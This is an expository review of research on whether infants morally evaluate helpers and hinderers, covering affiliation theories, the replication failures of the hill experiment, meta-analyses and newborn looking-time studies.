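Powell has since developed a different theory, in which infants do understand that one character can act for another's sake. In *Adopted Utility Calculus*, Powell (2022) proposes that infants start with a concept of affiliation based on how consistently one individual takes on another's goals and needs. The theory builds on the "naive utility calculus", the idea that people explain others' actions by assuming they weigh rewards against drawbacks. For example, an observer who sees someone walk a mile for a cake concludes that the person likes cake a lot.

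An observer can use the same reasoning to infer how much one individual cares about another. Let *w* be the weight that the helper gives to the climber's welfare. Pushing makes sense for the helper if *w* times the climber's benefit exceeds the helper's cost. If reaching the top has a benefit of 10 for the climber and pushing has a cost of 2 for the helper, an observer can infer that *w* is above 0.2. If the cost is 6, *w* must be above 0.6. A hinderer that accepts a cost of 2 to deprive the climber of 10 must have a *w* below −0.2. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which describes when selection favours helping, but here an observer uses it to infer *w*.

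Each *w* represents how much one individual cares about another, so the helper may care a great deal about the climber and nothing about anyone else. An observer who thought the helper was kind would expect it to have a fairly high *w* towards everybody. Powell argues that infants need only the concept of affiliation to respond as they do to imitation, similarity, helping and fairness, and that researchers need not also credit them with an innate moral sense.

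Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, describe two simpler concepts of helping that infants might have. Infants might understand that the helper wants to make the climber's goal possible, without weighing costs and benefits. Or they might see the helper and climber as a team with a single goal, without needing to understand that the helper has a goal about someone else's goal. The researchers emphasise that recognising what an action is for is separate from judging it good or bad, so a baby could do one without the other.

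Ashley Thomas's theory comes closer to morality. In *Cognitive representations of social relationships and their developmental origins*, Thomas proposes that humans, possibly including infants, represent a relationship's strength partly as a degree of obligation, meaning how strongly they expect the people in it to act in certain ways. An infant might then be surprised when a mother ignores her crying child, but not when a stranger ignores the child. This expectation resembles a norm, but the infant might only be predicting what mothers do.

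### Whom will the helper help next?

In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether infants expect a helper to be kind to everyone or only to the character it has already helped. They ran four preregistered experiments over video calls, each with 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months. In the first three experiments, the infants watched a cartoon character struggle to push a boulder up a hill. A helper pushed the character and boulder to the top, and a hinderer pushed them back down. The infants saw each event three times.

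In the next scene of the first experiment, the same character wanted to reach a platform, but a wall blocked its path. Either the helper or the hinderer then moved the wall. The infants looked longer when the hinderer moved it, which suggests that they expected help only from the helper. The second experiment was identical except that a newcomer, a lavender cone, wanted to reach the platform. This time the infants looked equally long whichever character moved the wall.

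| Experiment | What happened at test | Mean looking time | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hinderer or helper helped the original character | 20.9 or 17.2 seconds | 0.45 |
| 2 | Hinderer or helper helped a newcomer | 19.4 or 19.6 seconds | 0.001 |
| 3 | Helper chose the newcomer or the original character | 18.0 or 18.3 seconds | 0.05 |
| 4 | Helper chose the least or most favoured character | 8.7 or 7.4 seconds | 0.37 |

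If the infants had thought that the helper was kind and the hinderer unkind, they should have been surprised in both experiments when the hinderer helped. The results of the two experiments differed significantly (*p* < 0.05), which is more informative than one positive result and one null result. Similarity between the helper's movements also cannot easily explain the infants' expectation in the first experiment, because the helper pushed the character itself on the hill but moved a wall at the platform.

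The third experiment produced no clear result. The helper stood between the original character and a newcomer, both blocked by walls, and chose one to help. Infants who had inferred a relationship might have expected the helper to choose its old partner, but they looked equally long at both choices. Pepe and colleagues suggest that the infants did not know how much the helper cared about the newcomer, and so found either choice informative. This is reasonable because a man who carries his friend's bag may have an even closer friend. But the researchers offered this explanation after the prediction had failed, and infants with no idea of relationships would also have looked equally long.

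The researchers therefore designed a fourth experiment to test whether infants track how much a helper cares about different partners. Three characters, A, B and C, each had an alley, and balls rolled out of their reach. The helper helped A when A was alone, helped B rather than A, and helped C rather than B. The infants saw each event three times, so the helper had helped all three characters equally often. Then A and C appeared together for the first time. The infants looked longer when the helper chose A. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants had placed the characters on a single scale of how much the helper cared about them, with C above B and B above A.

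The infants may have predicted whom the helper would choose without ranking the characters. The helper had helped C every time C appeared, but had helped A in only three of its six appearances, so an infant who had noticed only that C always got help would also have expected C to get it again. A test with five characters would be better. If the helper chose each character over the one below it, the second and fourth would each have received help half the time, and infants could predict the choice between them only by combining the earlier choices. There was also just one helper, so the infants might have thought that C was a character anybody would help. A second helper with no known favourites would show whether they did.

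Even on the simpler reading, the infants' expectation depended on who needed help, so it could not have come from a belief that the helper was kind. But this does not show that infants cannot form such a belief. In the first two experiments, they saw the helper assist just one character, and adults would not infer much about someone's general kindness from that either. Pepe and colleagues suggest showing infants a character that helps many others equally. Infants might also infer a disposition from help that demands more of the helper, or from real harm instead of a blocked goal.

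The newcomer may also have made the second experiment harder. Pepe and colleagues argue that infants can keep track when the characters change, because they did so in the fourth experiment. But the infants already knew everyone in the final scene of that experiment, whereas the second experiment introduced a newcomer and a new goal together. Researchers could separate the two by introducing a newcomer on the original hill. The infants were also much older than the babies in the first helper studies, so their responses do not show how six-month-olds interpret the hill and cannot test Spelke's claim about infants under ten months.

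### From one victim to everyone

Other researchers have concluded that infants judge character, but in many of their experiments infants could have been tracking relationships instead. Pepe and colleagues discuss a study by Duh and others in which infants noticed when a helper began to hinder, or a hinderer began to help. The recipient was always the same, so infants could have noticed a change in the actor's character or in how it felt about the recipient. In another study, infants saw an actor help on some trials and an identical-looking one hinder on others, and inferred that two individuals were behind a screen. They may have thought that one was nice and the other mean, or that one liked the recipient and the other did not.

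Infants also expect the climber to have feelings about the helper. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* (2015) describes a version of the hill scenario in which the helper fails and rolls back down with the climber. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite this research as evidence that infants expect the climber to prefer even an unsuccessful helper. This expectation involves an inference about what the helper was trying to do, but it concerns the relationship between the two characters, and infants could form it without approving of either.

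Experiments that move from helping to fairness are more promising because the recipients are usually new. If infants see a character hinder someone and then expect it to treat strangers unfairly, they must have inferred more than a bad relationship between the character and its victim. However, Pepe and colleagues point out that infants in these studies generally look equally long at fair and unfair divisions by a hinderer, so they stop expecting fairness without coming to expect unfairness. Infants also do not usually expect both help and fairness from the same character.

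Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants may assume that someone who hands things out is a leader or caregiver, and so will share equally. A character on bad terms with others seems less likely to have that role. This explanation is still about relationships, but nobody has tested it, and it assumes that infants know something about social roles. It is also hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' first experiment, in which infants seemed to expect an aggressor to be unfair to two strangers. Infants who infer bad character would be expected to respond this way, though the pattern did not appear in the second experiment.

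Infants may track social relationships when they watch some behaviours and moral worth when they watch others. Helping a particular individual is often a sign of friendship, while fairness requires people to set friendship aside. Hitting someone may also reveal more about character than blocking a path does. To test this, researchers would need to compare how infants respond to helping, hitting and sharing when the recipients are the same familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

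### Sharing an orange

Some of the best-known evidence that infants track relationships comes from research on saliva sharing. People usually share food from mouth to mouth, or drink from the same straw, only with those they are close to. In 2022, Thomas and her colleagues reported that infants use this kind of sharing to infer who is close. Twenty infants aged eight and a half to ten months watched a woman chew a slice of orange, put it in a puppet's mouth and then put it back in her own. Another woman rolled a ball back and forth with the puppet. The puppet then sat between the women and cried. Sixteen infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, and on average the infants spent 67% of their looking time on her, apparently because they expected her to comfort the puppet.

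Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025), in *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, repeated the experiment in Vienna with 50 infants, the original films and an eye-tracker. Only 29 infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, and random looking would produce at least that many about 16% of the time. But infants spent 59% of their looking time on her, an effect about half the size of the original (*d* = 0.46 against 0.95). Ciftci and colleagues call this a partial replication and think looking time is the better measure, because it draws on several seconds of behaviour instead of a single glance.

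It is less clear that the infants were responding to saliva. They could not see any, but they could see one woman feeding the puppet, and people usually feed those they look after. Thomas and her colleagues also ran a version without visible food, in which a woman moved her finger from her mouth to the puppet's. Ciftci and colleagues reply that this too could look like feeding, since parents in many societies chew food for their babies. A test in which a woman fed the puppet without tasting the food herself would help to separate the two explanations.

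Whatever the clue was, infants applied it narrowly. Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas (2024), in *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, recall that when a new character cried, infants did not expect the woman who had shared saliva to respond. When her partner only spoke or asked for a ball, infants did not expect her to respond any more than the other woman. This matches the results of Pepe's first two experiments, with different actions and younger infants.

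Infants can also recognize that someone has a close relationship without preferring that person. When the two women later played peek-a-boo side by side, infants in both studies divided their attention almost equally between them. The theory that infants track relationships therefore does not explain by itself why babies reach for helpers. But both women had been friendly to the puppet, whereas a hinderer is hostile, so babies might still avoid characters that are on bad terms with someone.

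### A loyal ally or a good one?

If a baby thinks the helper cares only about the climber, the baby's preference for the helper is odd. The baby is a newcomer too, and infants in Pepe's second experiment did not expect the helper to be more helpful than the hinderer towards a newcomer. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues observe that researchers who use manual choice assume infants expect the helper's kindness to extend to them, although nobody has explained why they should. This is a problem for theories of partner choice as well as moral theories, because a character's treatment of the climber is useful to a baby only if it predicts how that character will treat others.

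Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants may value signs of loyalty, since someone who is a reliable friend to one partner might become one to another. Infants may also take sides. Adults usually like kind people but can prefer someone who is nasty to their rivals. Similarly, the babies who liked characters that treated hinderers badly may have sided with the hinderer's victim. Under both explanations, the preference is social and fairly sophisticated, but the baby doesn't need to think that hindering is wrong.

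Evidence that infants expect a generous character to help strangers would support the idea that they judge character. It would not be enough to show moral evaluation, because infants might just want a useful companion. Wynn and colleagues found that infants often give up a larger treat to avoid a mean character. This is stronger evidence because the infants chose against their immediate gain, but they may have been wary of how the mean character would treat them next.

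A better test would make the wrongdoer the baby's ally. Spelke describes an experiment by Thomas in which 12-month-olds watched their parent imitate one of two puppets. When a voice later called the baby by name, the baby looked at the imitated puppet, as if it were connected to the family. Researchers could create such a connection, check that infants prefer the imitated puppet, and then show it hindering a stranger while the other puppet helps. If infants want a loyal ally, they should still prefer the imitated puppet, since it has done nothing to them or their parent. If they switch to the other puppet, they would be judging their ally by how it treated a stranger.

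Infants might still switch because they fear the puppet will turn on them. To make this less likely, the researchers could first show the connected puppet repeatedly treating each infant's parent well and strangers badly, until the infants reliably expect both. If infants who know that they and their parent are safe with this puppet still prefer one that is kind to strangers, self-interest and loyalty would no longer explain their choice, and moral evaluation would be a much stronger explanation.

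## Whether the preference for helpers replicates

Explanations based on morality, association or relationships all try to explain the same finding, that babies favour the helper. Most of the evidence for it came from small experiments, many run by Hamlin and her colleagues. From 2015, other researchers had trouble reproducing it, and in 2025 a team of 37 laboratories reported that babies in the hill experiment showed no preference. Yet the latest analysis pooling the whole literature still shows a clear preference for good characters over bad ones.

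### Two boxes and a hill

In the original box experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that had helped to open the box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* describes two attempts to reproduce this result at the Central European University in Budapest, by different groups of experimenters. One group followed the published method as closely as it could, and the other slightly changed the puppet show and the procedure. Neither found a reliable preference for the helper. A clumsy puppeteer or an off-putting experimenter could explain one failure, but is less likely to explain two by different people.

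Nighbor and colleagues (2017), who gave infants repeated choices instead of one, did not find the preference either. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone tested the hill scenario with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. They showed a three-dimensional animated film of the hill to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and 16 reached for the helper. They suggested that this procedure might not reliably bring out the preference, or that the preference was weaker than the first studies had implied.

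Their 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates of choosing the helper reasonably compatible with their data, runs from 34% to 66%. That excludes a preference as strong as the one in the 2007 hill experiment, where 26 of 28 babies chose the helper, but it doesn't exclude a weaker one in which nearly two-thirds of babies do.

### What 16 babies can tell us

Suppose that 60% of all babies would reach for the helper, and a researcher tests 16 of them. By convention, a result is significant if babies with no preference would produce one at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. Babies with no preference would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, in about 8% of studies, so the researcher needs at least 13 babies to choose the helper. With a true rate of 60%, that will happen in only about 7% of studies. The other 93% will look like failures, even though the preference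 is real.

The successful studies will be misleading too, since at least 81% of the babies in each will have chosen the helper. If researchers publish only their successes, a weak preference will look strong and consistent. Selective publication can even make babies appear to have a preference when they have none. If 37 laboratories each tested eight babies with no preference, there would be a 73% chance that seven or eight babies chose the helper in at least one laboratory.

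Small samples can also mislead careful researchers planning a study. Before their first experiment on inconsistent puppets, Woo and colleagues tried the procedure on nine infants, who seemed to favour the nicer puppet much more strongly when the inconsistent puppet was the mostly kind one. The researchers calculated that if this difference was real, testing 48 infants would give them a practically 100% chance of detecting it, but when they did so they found no significant difference.

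### Pooling the evidence

In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled 62 results from 26 papers in which infants chose between good and bad characters. Overall, the infants preferred the good ones, and the preference was stronger when the characters gave or took things than when they helped or hindered.

In *Prosocial evaluation*, Tan (2024) added 55 results from 23 further papers. The project began as a graduate student's coursework and was posted online as an informal write-up, but Tan is unusually open about what went into it. For manual tasks, in which infants mostly reached for a character or gave it something, Tan estimated that 58% of infants favoured the good character (confidence interval 56% to 61%).

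A preference of 58% is real but very hard to detect in one laboratory. Tan calculated that a researcher would need 224 infants for an 80% chance of a significant result, many more than any of the pooled studies had tested. Calculating directly for single choices gives a number nearer 300. On either figure, failures like those in Budapest should be expected most of the time, so they are weak evidence against a preference of this size. But if the preference is this small, the early studies need explaining, because 75% to 100% of the infants in them chose the helper.

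In Tan's data, the estimated effect shrank as studies accumulated and levelled off from about 2018, which often happens when the most striking results are published first. Effects tended to be larger in studies from Hamlin's laboratory than in those from other laboratories, although the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.094). Her team may be better at keeping babies interested, or its early samples may have shown larger effects by chance.

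Pooling studies cannot make up for results that nobody reported. Researchers can avoid this problem by agreeing on a method, testing many babies and publishing whatever they find.

### Thirty-seven laboratories

The ManyBabies Consortium, founded in 2015 to run such studies, has grown to more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries. Its fourth project repeated the hill experiment, with Hamlin among the authors. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that the researchers registered their plans in advance and tested 1,018 infants on five continents. The infants were between five and a half and ten and a half months old, a range that includes both ages in the 2007 experiment. The researchers kept data from 567 of them.

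Some of the babies watched a film of the hill scenario, while the others saw characters push an inanimate object up or down. Each baby could then reach for one of the two characters. In the social condition, 149 of 302 babies (49.34%) chose the helper, and in the nonsocial condition, 148 of 265 (55.85%) chose the character that had pushed the object up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

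The confidence interval for the share of babies choosing the helper runs from 44% to 55%, which excludes Tan's estimate of 58%. If 58% were the true rate in this experiment, only about one study in 700 would find so few babies choosing the helper. These calculations assume the babies are independent draws from one population, and differences between laboratories would widen the interval a little.

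The comparison between the two conditions is worse for the original claim. In 2007, 93% of babies chose the helper but only 42% chose the character that had pushed the eyeless disc upwards. That gap of 51 percentage points was the main reason to think that babies cared about helping rather than pushing. In the new study the gap was 6.5 points in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval from 15 points in favour of the upward pusher to less than 2 points in favour of the helper. Any effect of helping as such in this version of the experiment was therefore probably very small. The slight preference for the upward pusher may be due to chance, since indifferent babies would produce one as large in about one study in 15.

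The article concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, does not exist, or develops later. Later development is the least convincing explanation because the infants in Schlingloff's study were already about 15 months old, and Tan found no change in the preference between 3 and 36 months.

The journal published a correction to the article later in 2025. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of the consortium's first decade, Hamlin and some of the article's other authors still say the result did not support the hypothesis. They add that it is difficult to tell whether the fault lay with the phenomenon, the chosen method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

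Infants can show a shared preference even when they are tested in dozens of laboratories. In the consortium's first project, infants across 67 laboratories preferred the high-pitched, melodic way in which many adults talk to babies, although the strength of the preference varied enormously and a handful of laboratories found the reverse. But that project measured infants' attention, not their reaching, and McMillan and colleagues report that the next two projects, like the fourth, produced null or reversed results. Nobody has yet shown that a reaching test run in many laboratories can detect a preference known to exist. Future studies could include a choice with a predictable answer, such as a bright toy against a plain block. If babies chose at random there too, a null result for helpers would be weak evidence against a preference for them.

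### Objections made before and after

Any failed replication differs from the original study in some way, and it is easy to decide afterwards that the difference explains the failure. Objections to a replication's method deserve more weight if someone raised them before the results were known.

Woo and colleagues argue that the preference may be stronger in the ball scenario, while most replications have used the hill or the box. Margoni and Surian reported in 2018 that helping and hindering produced smaller effects than giving and taking. Woo and colleagues may be right, but their defence weakens another part of the nativist case. The argument that the preference is unlearned is strongest for the hill, whereas people hand babies things and take things away from them every day. If the preference appears reliably only when a character returns a ball, it is more plausible that babies learned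 it.

The effect of using film is less clear. Margoni and Surian had found no difference between live shows and films, but Tan, with more studies, found that live shows produced larger effects (*p* = 0.007). Tan reported this in October 2024, shortly before the results of the large study appeared in print but long after its design was fixed. Babies can still choose the helper after watching a film, as the infants Hamlin tested in Vancouver did after watching the hill show on a television. In live shows, the puppeteers know who the helper is and might move it more gently or attractively without meaning to, whereas every baby who watches a film sees the same thing. If live shows do produce larger effects, that could be because babies understand them better or because puppeteers give babies extra cues.

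In 2017, Nighbor and colleagues criticised the use of single reaches, which applied to successful experiments as much as to failed ones. Woo and colleagues now defend the preference with a similar point, that a baby reaches once, for one character or the other, while looking varies continuously over half a minute. They add that the person who offers the characters must not know which one helped and so is usually a stranger, which means the result may depend on how comfortable the baby feels.

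Noise of this kind would pull the results towards 50%, but only a great deal of it could hide a substantial preference in a sample of 302 babies. If 70% of babies prefer the helper, but half of all babies ignore their preference and grab at random, the helper should still get 60% of the choices, which is about 181 rather than the 149 it got. For the rate to fall to 55%, the upper end of the confidence interval, three-quarters of the babies would have to grab at random. If that many did, it would be hard to explain why 26 of 28 babies chose the helper in 2007, when the same method was used.

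Other objections came only after the results. One is that the laboratories excluded 451 infants, or 44% of those they tested. That is a lot, although Hamlin excluded 38% in her 2015 comparison of the two sets of hill films. Exclusions could hide a preference only if the excluded babies would have favoured the helper more than the others did, and there is no obvious reason why fussy or distracted babies would. Tan also found that studies that excluded more infants for choosing neither character, or both, did not have significantly different results (*p* = 0.44).

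Woo and colleagues also point out that the laboratories tested babies shortly after the pandemic lockdowns, when babies had met few people and may have been unusually wary of an unfamiliar experimenter. This is possible, and comparing places with longer and shorter lockdowns in the consortium's data might partly test it. But the Budapest experiments and Schlingloff's failed to replicate the preference before the pandemic began.

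### Forty-nine per cent or sixty-four

After the large replication failed, Margoni and Tan (2026) updated the earlier meta-analysis in *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*. They pooled 181 published and unpublished results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months, including studies of visual preference as well as manual choice. Infants preferred the character who helped, comforted or acted fairly 64% of the time.

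| Evidence | Share favouring the good character | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill experiment of 2007 (28 infants) | 93% | 77–98% |
| Schlingloff and colleagues (32 infants) | 50% | 34–66% |
| Tan, manual tasks only | 58% | 56–61% |
| *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, social condition (302 infants) | 49% | 44–55% |
| Margoni and Tan (4,036 infants) | 64% | 61–68% |

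The last two intervals do not overlap, but they estimate different things. The large replication tested one version of one scenario, whereas the meta-analysis averages over scenarios involving hills, balls, strawberries and slaps. Babies could prefer good characters in most of these scenarios and still be indifferent to the ones in the hill film. The narrow interval around 64% is for the average and does not measure how widely individual experiments vary around it.

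However, Margoni and Tan also found that the preference was largely stable across scenarios, ages and types of measure. This counts against the objections to the hill and to reaching, which imply that the scenario and the type of measure make a considerable difference. The results did vary with whether babies saw a live show or a film, and larger studies found smaller effects.

The best reason to doubt the figure of 64% is that smaller studies tend to find larger effects. This would happen if small studies were published mainly when they succeeded. Margoni and Tan found no evidence of publication bias, and the pattern could have a harmless cause, such as small studies using live shows more often. But small studies can overstate effects even if every study is published, because researchers may stop testing when the results look good or choose among several reasonable ways to analyse the same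 data.

The experiments on inconsistent puppets show how much the choice of analysis can matter. In the one where the inconsistent act came last, Woo and colleagues first compared raw looking times and found that infants looked significantly longer at the nicer puppet (12.0 seconds against 9.6, *p* = 0.028). They then realised that this analysis ignored that both puppets were on screen together, so more time on one meant less for the other. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the nicer puppet, which was not significant (*p* = 0.074), and a simple count of infants was not significant either (*p* = 0.47). The researchers reported all three analyses and did not treat the experiment as a success. If they had reported only the first, as originally planned, the literature would have gained another positive result.

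### When babies look instead of reaching

The most encouraging recent result comes from the first experiment in the same series, which used consistent puppets. Infants watched recorded shows at home, then saw the two puppets side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked whom they liked. Of the 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helper. On average, infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and this time all three analyses gave the same result. The experimenter who timed their looking did not know which puppet had helped.

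This preregistered experiment was a well-controlled success, and it shows that a film can be enough to elicit the preference. But it differed from the 37-laboratory study in its scenario, measure, setting and the age of the infants, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Tan's analysis found larger effects in looking-time studies and suggested that most such studies would succeed with 23 infants. This may not mean that looking is the better measure of preference, because the analysis combined studies of what infants prefer with studies of what they expect, and the studies of expectation tended to find larger effects. The difference between looking and manual tasks was also not significant (*p* = 0.086).

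The preference also disappeared when the inconsistent act came first. Infants then looked at the nicer puppet for 8.8 seconds and at the other for 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each inconsistent puppet was paired with a consistent one, so infants could have shown a clearer preference just by favouring the puppet that always helped or avoiding the one that always hindered, without forming a balanced opinion of the inconsistent puppet.

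Woo and colleagues designed these experiments to be easier for infants than a 2017 study by Steckler, Woo and Hamlin, in which nine-month-olds also failed to choose between such characters. The earlier study used the box scenario and showed two typical acts before the inconsistent one, while the new study used the ball scenario and showed four. Even so, when the inconsistent act came last, infants' looking time from the fourth trial to the fifth did not rise significantly more for the inconsistent puppet (1.5 seconds) than for the consistent one (0.2 seconds).

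The researchers suggest that infants' ability to evaluate others may be so fragile that any inconsistency overwhelms it, or that infants may find inconsistency within one individual especially difficult. A study of older children by Yucel and colleagues gives the second idea some support. Four-year-olds preferred characters who were always kind to those who were always unkind, but did not reliably distinguish either from characters who were only sometimes kind. Four-year-olds can certainly judge people, so infants who fail the same kind of test may be able to judge them too.

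The result of 22 of 24 may also have been due to chance, or infants may need the puppets to take turns, which only the consistent puppets did. Researchers could test the second possibility by showing consistent puppets one after the other, without alternating. If the preference disappeared, the inconsistent acts would not be the cause of the later failures.

### Noticing without choosing

Recordings of brain activity can show that infants distinguish helping from hindering even when they don't prefer to reach for the helper. In 2015 Cowell and Decety reported that infants' and toddlers' brains responded differently to helpful and harmful scenes, but Woo and colleagues list the study among those that did not find a preference for reaching for the helper. Soleimani and colleagues also found different brain responses to the helper and the hinderer, but no clear sign that infants wanted to approach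 one or avoid the other.

If babies choose at random, these results suggest it is probably not because they missed what happened. But babies can tell two events apart without caring which is better, and the events in these films also look different. A brain response to the difference might be the beginning of an evaluation, or the babies might only be recognizing that one puppet gave and the other took.

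Weak measures also limit what researchers can learn about moral development. McMillan and colleagues warn that a task may reveal a preference in a group but little about any one baby, who might respond differently on another day. They cite the consortium's work on speech, in which infants' preference for baby talk did not predict the size of their later vocabulary, but the measure of preference was so unreliable that the result is hard to interpret. The same problem arises in testing whether babies who favour helpers become children with firmer moral judgments. If most of the variation in a single reach is chance, the reach will not predict later judgments even if a moral core does last through life. Researchers would first need to show that a baby who chooses the helper once tends to choose it again a few days later.

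## Newborns and other animals

Even the youngest babies in the helper experiments had three months of experience. Researchers can greatly reduce what babies could have learned by testing them within days of birth. They can also look for the same preference in other species. If apes and monkeys share it, humans and these species may have inherited it from a common ancestor. If none of them have it, it probably arose after the human line separated from theirs. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret, because newborns can do little except look, and researchers cannot explain to an ape what a cartoon represents.

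### Ninety babies in Catania

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested 90 babies aged about five days at a hospital in Catania, Sicily, for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. Each baby had recently fed and sat awake on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen. Hamlin, one of the four researchers, says in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that newborns see fairly well at close range and that movement captures their attention, so the films showed only plain grey balls making simple, repeated movements. Two films played side by side for a minute, then swapped sides and played for another minute. A coder who did not know which film was on which side timed the baby's looking from a video of the baby.

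In the first experiment, one ball twice moved a little way towards a second ball and back. In the approach film, the second ball then came over and stopped beside the first. In the avoidance film, the second ball came part of the way and backed off. Eighteen babies watched these films, and another 18 watched control films in which the first ball never moved, so the second ball seemed to approach or avoid a lifeless object.

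The second experiment used a simplified hill scenario. A ball in the middle of a slope twice moved up a little and slid back. Another ball then pushed it to the top from below, or to the bottom from above. Again 18 babies saw these films and 18 saw control films, in which the ball on the slope stayed still until the other ball pushed it. In a third experiment, 18 more babies saw the helping and hindering films from the second.

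| Films | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Control: first ball lifeless | 30.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Control: ball on slope lifeless | 31.6 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
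| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If babies had no preference, any one group would show a split as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. Across the three groups, 42 of 54 babies looked longer at the friendlier film, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 19,000 tries. The babies' looking also differed significantly between the social films and the control films, both for approach (*p* = 0.007) and for helping (*p* = 0.003).

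The babies might have learned the first preference. People approach newborns many times a day. Geraci and colleagues point out that this leads to heel pricks and nappy changes as well as cuddles and milk, but babies are presumably fed more often than they have their heels pricked. If they can learn to prefer their mother's face within a few hours, five days may be enough to learn that approach usually leads to something good. Learning is a much less plausible explanation for the second preference, because newborns sleep most of the time, see little beyond their immediate surroundings and have almost certainly never watched one thing push another up a slope.

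### What the newborns may have seen

The control films rule out the simplest alternative, that newborns just like to watch things go up, but not every explanation based on movement. Two balls moved by themselves in the social films and only one did in the control films, so the controls removed a good deal of movement along with the first ball's apparent struggle and the impression that the balls were responding to each other. Newborns may like to see a self-moving object rise, whether or not it seems to be trying to.

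A level track would provide a better test. One ball would repeatedly set off towards one end and move back, and another would push it either to that end or to the opposite one. The first ball would set off to the left for half of the babies and to the right for the rest. If both groups preferred the helpful push, they could not be responding to height, gravity or a favoured direction.

In an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2025) suggests that gravity may have influenced the results, because newborns may find a ball going uphill surprising. She notes that the control group did not look longer at the upward push, but that it also spent less time looking at the films overall, which could have affected the comparison. But the difference in total looking time was only about seven seconds and was not significant. A lifeless ball going uphill should also surprise a baby at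 least as much as one that can move by itself. Young also suggests that newborns watch an approaching ball because it might be a threat. This could explain the first experiment but not the second, in which the hinderer would seem more threatening.

The control group's overall average in the second experiment obscures a change between the first and second minutes. In the first minute, these babies looked longer at the ball going down (22.8 seconds) than at the ball going up (12.9), a significant difference that slightly reversed in the second minute. The babies who saw real helping and hindering showed nearly all of their preference in the first minute (27.5 seconds against 12.8) and almost none in the second (18.1 against 17.2). The contrast between the groups therefore depends largely on the first minute, when they had opposite preferences. When Geraci and colleagues repeated the helping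 films, the preference was about equally strong in both minutes.

The team had planned to repeat the control films too, but Geraci was moving to another university and would soon lose access to newborns, so they tested the social films first and ran out of time. The evidence that newborns distinguish helping from merely pushing an object uphill therefore comes from one comparison of 18 babies with 18 others. All the babies were white, had Italian parents and were born at full term, and the same team tested them all at one hospital with its own films. If something in the films other than helping attracted the newborns, repeating the experiment with the same films would not reveal it.

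Some of the published statistics are also wrong. An effect size, *d*, expresses a difference in units of its typical variation. For the first minute of the helping films, Geraci and colleagues report a test statistic of *t*(17) = 2.819 and *d* = 5.17, which would be a gigantic effect. With 18 babies, that test statistic implies a *d* of 2.819/√18, or about 0.66. Another common method, which divides by the variation in looking times, gives about 1.25. The article also reports *d* = 4.51 for the control group's first minute, where the test statistic implies 0.62, and one of its confidence intervals seems to have lost a minus sign. These errors do not undermine the main result, because the looking times, confidence intervals and test statistics for the three overall comparisons are consistent. The raw data are available to download for further checks. The larger effect sizes are too unreliable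 to quote or to use in planning a replication.

The newborns' preference also differs from that of the older babies in the original hill experiment, who watched helping and hindering for about equally long and then chose the helper. The newborns watched one event longer than the other while both were happening. They could not show a preference for either character, because the helper and the hinderer were identical grey balls. They may have liked the event they watched longer, or found it easier or more interesting to follow.

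Geraci and colleagues concede that their results do not show whether the preference is moral or merely social. In films simple enough for newborns, a ball that helps another also tends to act together with it, so newborns may prefer social alignment to conflict, as researchers who think infants track affiliation would expect. Geraci and colleagues also suggest that newborns may not need to reason about goals. Parts of the adult visual system respond differently to chasing, helping and hindering, and some of this processing may work from birth. A newborn could then tell helping from hindering much as it tells a face from a scrambled face, without judging anyone. The newborn would still be sensitive, without having learned it, to a difference that matters in morality.

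No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment yet. It is also unclear how the result fits with the null result for older babies in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Hamlin discussed this question in *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate. According to the episode notes, she has recently struggled to reproduce classic findings in her laboratory, but not online. Differences in method may explain the contrast between newborns and older babies, or an early bias in attention may fade. An ability seen at five days may no longer be visible at six months. For example, newborns held upright make stepping movements that usually disappear within a few months, long before they learn to walk.

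### Other newborns' cries and inexperienced chicks

An older argument for inborn concern is that newborns tend to cry when they hear another newborn cry, which some psychologists regard as a primitive form of empathy. Experiments conflict on whether another baby's cry upsets newborns more than their own. The studies cited by Geraci and colleagues found that it does, which would mean that the noise alone does not explain their distress. But their own cry may upset them less because it is more familiar.

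This contagious crying is not empathy by Ruffman and Kong's standard. It might have evolved for a selfish reason, because a baby who stays quiet while another cries may have to wait longer for milk. Researchers would have evidence of concern only if babies attended to the crying infant or tried to relieve its distress, which newborns can hardly do.

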